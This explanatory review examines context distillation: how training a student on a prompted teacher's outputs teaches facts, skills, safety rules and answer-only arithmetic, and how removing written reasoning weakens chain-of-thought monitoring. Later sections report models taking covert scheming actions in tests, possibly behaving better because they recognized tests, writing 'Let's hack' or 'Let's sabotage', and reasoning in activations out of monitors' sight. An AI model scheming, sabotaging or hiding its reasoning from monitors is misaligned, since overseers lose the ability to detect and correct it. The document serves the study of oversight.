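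The on-policy method is weaker when the student never does what the prompt requires. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, selected math problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on the teacher's text helped substantially, while on-policy training barely helped. They also taught a model invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. The model learned all of them quickly when trained on the teacher's text, but learned the shortest first and the longest last when trained on-policy. The teacher only scores what the student writes, so the end of an answer is hard to learn until the student starts producing the beginning.

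The direction of the KL divergence also affects what the student learns. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026), the facts are entries in random tables and the skill is combining known entries in a new order. With reverse KL, students reached 79.10% on new combinations but only 13.12% on new facts. Forward KL restored much of the factual learning, even when students trained on their own text. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a correct answer to which the student gives almost no probability has little effect on the loss. Tang and Yang's teachers had extra training instead of a prompt, but Hao and colleagues' on-policy runs used the same loss, which may explain part of their result. The older method that Ye and colleagues criticize therefore seems better for teaching new facts.

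### When the prompt returns

If a student has fully absorbed a prompt, seeing it again should make no difference. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this after on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and 15.7% of the answers it had got right without the prompt became wrong. This share reached 41.2% in games, but the model chose its moves partly at random, so it would have lost some of those games on a second try anyway. The medical and safety tests don't have this problem.

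This probably happens because the loss applies only to the student without the prompt, so nothing in training controls what the changed parameters do when the prompt is there. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the student's outputs with and without the prompt, and the 15.7% fell to 1.6%. They ran each experiment with only one random seed.

Their results also cast doubt on whether distillation beats prompting. They optimized a prompt for each model and averaged the last three saved versions of each student instead of picking the best. The student without the prompt then did slightly worse than the original model with it in seven of eight medical and safety comparisons.

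A gain in accuracy may not come from the prompt's content. Hao and colleagues gave the teacher correct solutions to math problems, and the on-policy student improved by 10.6 points on three competitions. When they replaced the solutions with an instruction to answer quickly, the student improved by 17.5 points. Solutions to the wrong problems also produced substantial gains. Much of the improvement may come from the student becoming more decisive. Testing whether the student has internalized a prompt therefore requires questions that only someone who had read the prompt could answer.

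Even then, the student may be able to use what it learned in fewer ways than a model that has the text in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities. With the whole dataset in context, the model could name almost every celebrity from a description. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, it scored near zero, because it always chose names that had come last in other training sentences. The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, and when the facts formed a larger connected system, fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some of them.

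Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a model generate inferences from the data in its context and adding these to the training set. This is close to context distillation, in which a model with the context also generates the training material. It suggests that a distilled fact will be most reliable for the kinds of question in the input distribution. For example, if someone distils a company handbook by asking what each rule permits, the student may not be able to identify which rule forbids a given action.

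### Assistants, safety rules and coding hints

Askell and colleagues first used context distillation to make a language model act as an assistant. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted model often avoided harmful behavior. Distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

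OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies a similar procedure to safety rules. OpenAI puts the relevant rules in the system prompt, has a model reason about them and answer, removes the system prompt, and fine-tunes on the remaining text. It then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes OpenAI's generation of the fine-tuning data as context distillation. Unlike the scratchpad experiments of 2022, this method keeps the reasoning, so the trained model can recall and discuss the rules before it answers. OpenAI later used this method to train its o3 model on rules against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%,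 though the model may have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests.

The two companies that Zhong and Snell later joined also use the idea. Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a recipe for its training service, Tinker, cites both the 2021 Anthropic paper and the 2022 paper. In its example, a model learns to label the language of a text without the instructions that define the labels. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 learns from a copy of itself that has a hint about the desired behavior in its context.

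Someone who inspects only a model's prompt will miss instructions that were trained into its weights. Snell and colleagues gave a teacher negative film reviews and told it to end them on a positive note. The student's prompt asked only for a continuation, yet its average score for how positive the endings were, as judged by GPT-3, rose from 0.24 to 0.96. The task numbers would be even harder to interpret, since a reader could not tell that "[0]" stands for a full set of instructions.

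The fine-tuning data may not help either, because deliberative alignment removes the system prompts from it. An inspector would need the prompts given to the teacher. Without them, the best available check is to compare the model's answers before and after distillation, with no prompt in either case. Testing whether a suspected prompt changes the model's answers is less reliable, because the students in Wang and colleagues' experiments often changed their answers when they were again given a prompt they had already learned.

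## Training a model to answer without writing out its reasoning

In most of the 2022 experiments, the answer extractor kept the teacher's whole output. For arithmetic, it deleted the teacher's scratchpad, so the student trained only on the final answer. The simplified example below shows the teacher's and student's inputs and outputs for 367 + 435.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 367 + 435, in a prompt that calls for written steps | 367 + 435, in a prompt that calls for an immediate answer |
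| Writes | 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1; 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1; 3 + 4 + 1 = 8; answer 802 | 802 |

The answer's first digit, 8, depends on both carries. Without the carry from 7 + 5, the tens would add up to 9, nothing would carry into the hundreds, and the answer would start with 7. The student has to account for both carries before it writes the first digit, even though they don't appear anywhere in its training data.

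### Addition without a scratchpad

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model from Google, on 500 sums with the steps written out in a scratchpad. This model, the teacher, got 93% of its sums right on numbers of up to eight digits. Before distillation, the student got 0% right when answering directly. Afterwards it got 94.7% of 10,000 new sums right, using one-eighth as many tokens as the teacher. The student scored slightly higher than the teacher, perhaps because the teacher's mistakes formed no pattern it could learn.

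The researchers also tried two other ways of using scratchpads. Training on scratchpads first and direct answers second gave 72%, and training on both together gave 61%. The paper describes the amount of training data as equal but does not specify whether this includes the sums the teacher labeled. If only the original 500 are counted, the distilled student was trained on many more sums than the baselines were, and the comparison has the same weakness as the one with direct training on SQL examples.

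The gain was much smaller in Tk-Instruct, the 11-billion-parameter model from the instruction tests. Its teacher solved 97% of sums with a scratchpad, but distillation raised the student's direct accuracy only from 1% to 17%. This student probably had too little training. It made three passes through 10,000 sums, whereas the paper lists 1,000 passes for the T5-small runs. The researchers mixed in 65,536 examples of other tasks to keep the student from forgetting how to follow instructions, and its Rouge-L score on those tasks barely changed, from 57 to 58.

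In his dissertation, Snell describes context distillation as computation done ahead of time, which lets a model answer quickly "without meaningfully sacrificing performance". That is true of T5-small, but the larger student lost most of its teacher's accuracy.

Tk-Instruct also improved from 17% to 30% on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have between them, so some of what it learned carried over to questions with different wording. But the researchers did not train a comparison student on the same sums with answers from a calculator, which would have shown whether the teacher's reasoning mattered or practice alone was enough. In this experiment, the student started from the original Tk-Instruct, which had not trained on the 500 scratchpads, and it learned only from the teacher's answers and their probabilities.

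### What the student may have learned

"Internalized reasoning" can mean that the student gives the answers the teacher gave with a scratchpad, or that it carries out the same steps in its hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The student may instead have found a shortcut that usually gives the same answers.

The test on unseen sums supports only the claim about answers. It rules out simple memorization, since there are about ten quadrillion pairs of numbers with up to eight digits. But a student could do just as well with a shortcut that works out each digit of the answer from only its own column and the two columns to the right. The shortcut fails only when a carry passes through at least two consecutive columns that each add up to 9. This is rare with random eight-digit numbers, so the shortcut gets about 97% of sums completely right, which is more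 than T5-small did. On 3,333,337 + 6,666,664, it would give 9,999,001 instead of 10,000,001.

Nothing suggests that T5-small learned this rule, but it could have achieved its score without ever carrying a 1 further than that. An easy test would be to give it sums chosen for their long carries. Another would be to give it longer numbers, since a general method of carrying should also work for nine or ten digits. Failure on longer numbers would be harder to interpret, because a model can have learned to carry and still mishandle positions that were absent from its training data.

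Tests inside the network would be more direct. Researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the carry from each column using the network's hidden activations. If it succeeded, that would show that the activations contain the carry, though the network might not use it. To check whether it does, they could replace the activations that encode a carry with those from a similar sum without one, and see whether the next digit changes by one. The 2022 paper reports none of these tests.

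### Removing the steps gradually

Two papers from 2024 extended the idea. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Ping Yu and colleagues trained models on the final answers from several slower prompting methods, which worked for some methods but not for step-by-step math. Yuntian Deng and colleagues removed the written steps a few at a time. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) then examined the internals of a model trained with Deng's method.

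Their transformer had two layers with four attention heads each and multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers. At first, its training examples included the full working. With each pass through the data, the researchers cut eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The model then solved all 1,000 test problems. When trained on questions and answers alone, the same network got about 1% right, as did a 12-layer network.

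The 2022 method is close to training on answers alone, because its extractor deletes all the written reasoning at once. It might therefore fail on multiplication even with a perfect teacher, although a student that starts from the teacher's weights, as in the basic method, may have an advantage.

The network trained only on answers never learned the middle digits, the fourth through the seventh, which depend on many pairs of input digits. Bai and colleagues then added a second loss that trained the network to track the running total behind each digit, and accuracy rose to 99% with no written working. As with the copying tasks of 2021, the network could represent the solution, but ordinary training did not find it. The researchers write that scaling does not help, but they also cite a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95%, so a large enough increase in size may help.

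The successful network does compute in steps. In its first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product. Heads in the second layer then collect the products that the next digit of the answer requires. But these steps differ from the ones in the written working. For 12 × 34, the working would give 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the total, 408. The attention patterns correspond to a method that finds one digit of the answer at a time:

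- units: 2 × 4 = 8
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
- hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4

Training on written steps seems to have taught the model a different procedure, though not a crude shortcut. The evidence comes from attention patterns, probes for the running total, and changes to the input digits. Bai and colleagues did not alter the stored products directly, so it is less certain how much the network relies on them.

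Multiplication may also be hard mainly because of how the digits are laid out. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), arranging the digit products in a two-dimensional grid makes every step local, and a network with 321 parameters can then learn the task. Written reasoning gives a transformer more steps but leaves the digits in a single line, which is why, the paper argues, it only partly helps.

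### What current models solve without written steps

General-purpose models can now solve fairly hard problems without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests on 3,000 arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations, and on 907 mostly easy competition math problems. On problems as difficult as one sample problem, Claude Opus 4.5 got 38% right when the prompt stated each problem several times.

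Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. Without chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, the horizon has doubled about once a year. An earlier study of software agents that could reason in writing found that their horizon doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes the gap to written reasoning, which it says accounts for most progress since GPT-4. Some of the paper's questions test factual recall, so part of the growth without CoT may reflect better memory.

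The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since found a much larger jump. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would take almost three years. The two studies are hard to compare because AISI's figures cover only math and both times are estimates of difficulty.

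A model can get better at reasoning without written steps even if nobody deletes its scratchpad. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this happens when pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture.

### What a monitor loses

The 2022 paper treats the scratchpad as overhead and does not discuss how it helps people check the model. If a teacher answers 367 + 435 with 792, its scratchpad may show that it forgot a carry. A distilled student could give the same answer with no working to inspect. Losing the working matters little for sums, which a calculator can check, but much more for an AI agent whose reasoning may contain the only sign of what it is trying to do.

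UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is part of that evidence, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. On hard tasks, a model may need to write its reasoning down, because it can compute only so many steps in a row for a single token. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to reason in writing. That tendency is less dependable, because it could be overridden by further training or by the model knowing that it is being monitored.

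Context distillation can train a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. T5-small needed a scratchpad to add numbers before distillation, but not afterwards. If someone then asked the distilled model to show its working, the working would be weaker evidence of how it got the answer, because the model could have produced the same answer without it.

Removing written reasoning can lose evidence of misbehavior, even though that reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. They agree that written reasoning is incomplete, and they warn that a model's text can look harmless while harmful reasoning takes place in its activations.

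The reply is also weakest in the cases where distillation changes the model most. T5-small got no sums right without its scratchpad, so the scratchpad must have contributed to the teacher's answers. When a model can already answer a question directly, its written steps may contribute nothing to the answer, and a monitor loses less information if they are deleted.

Monitoring is getting harder in any case. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than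 earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability, and that the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request into a filing to its AI Office.

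According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A developer who distils a scratchpad can also keep the teacher and give it any question on which the student's answer looks suspicious. The teacher's written steps would explain the teacher's answer, but the student may have used different steps, as the multiplication network apparently did.
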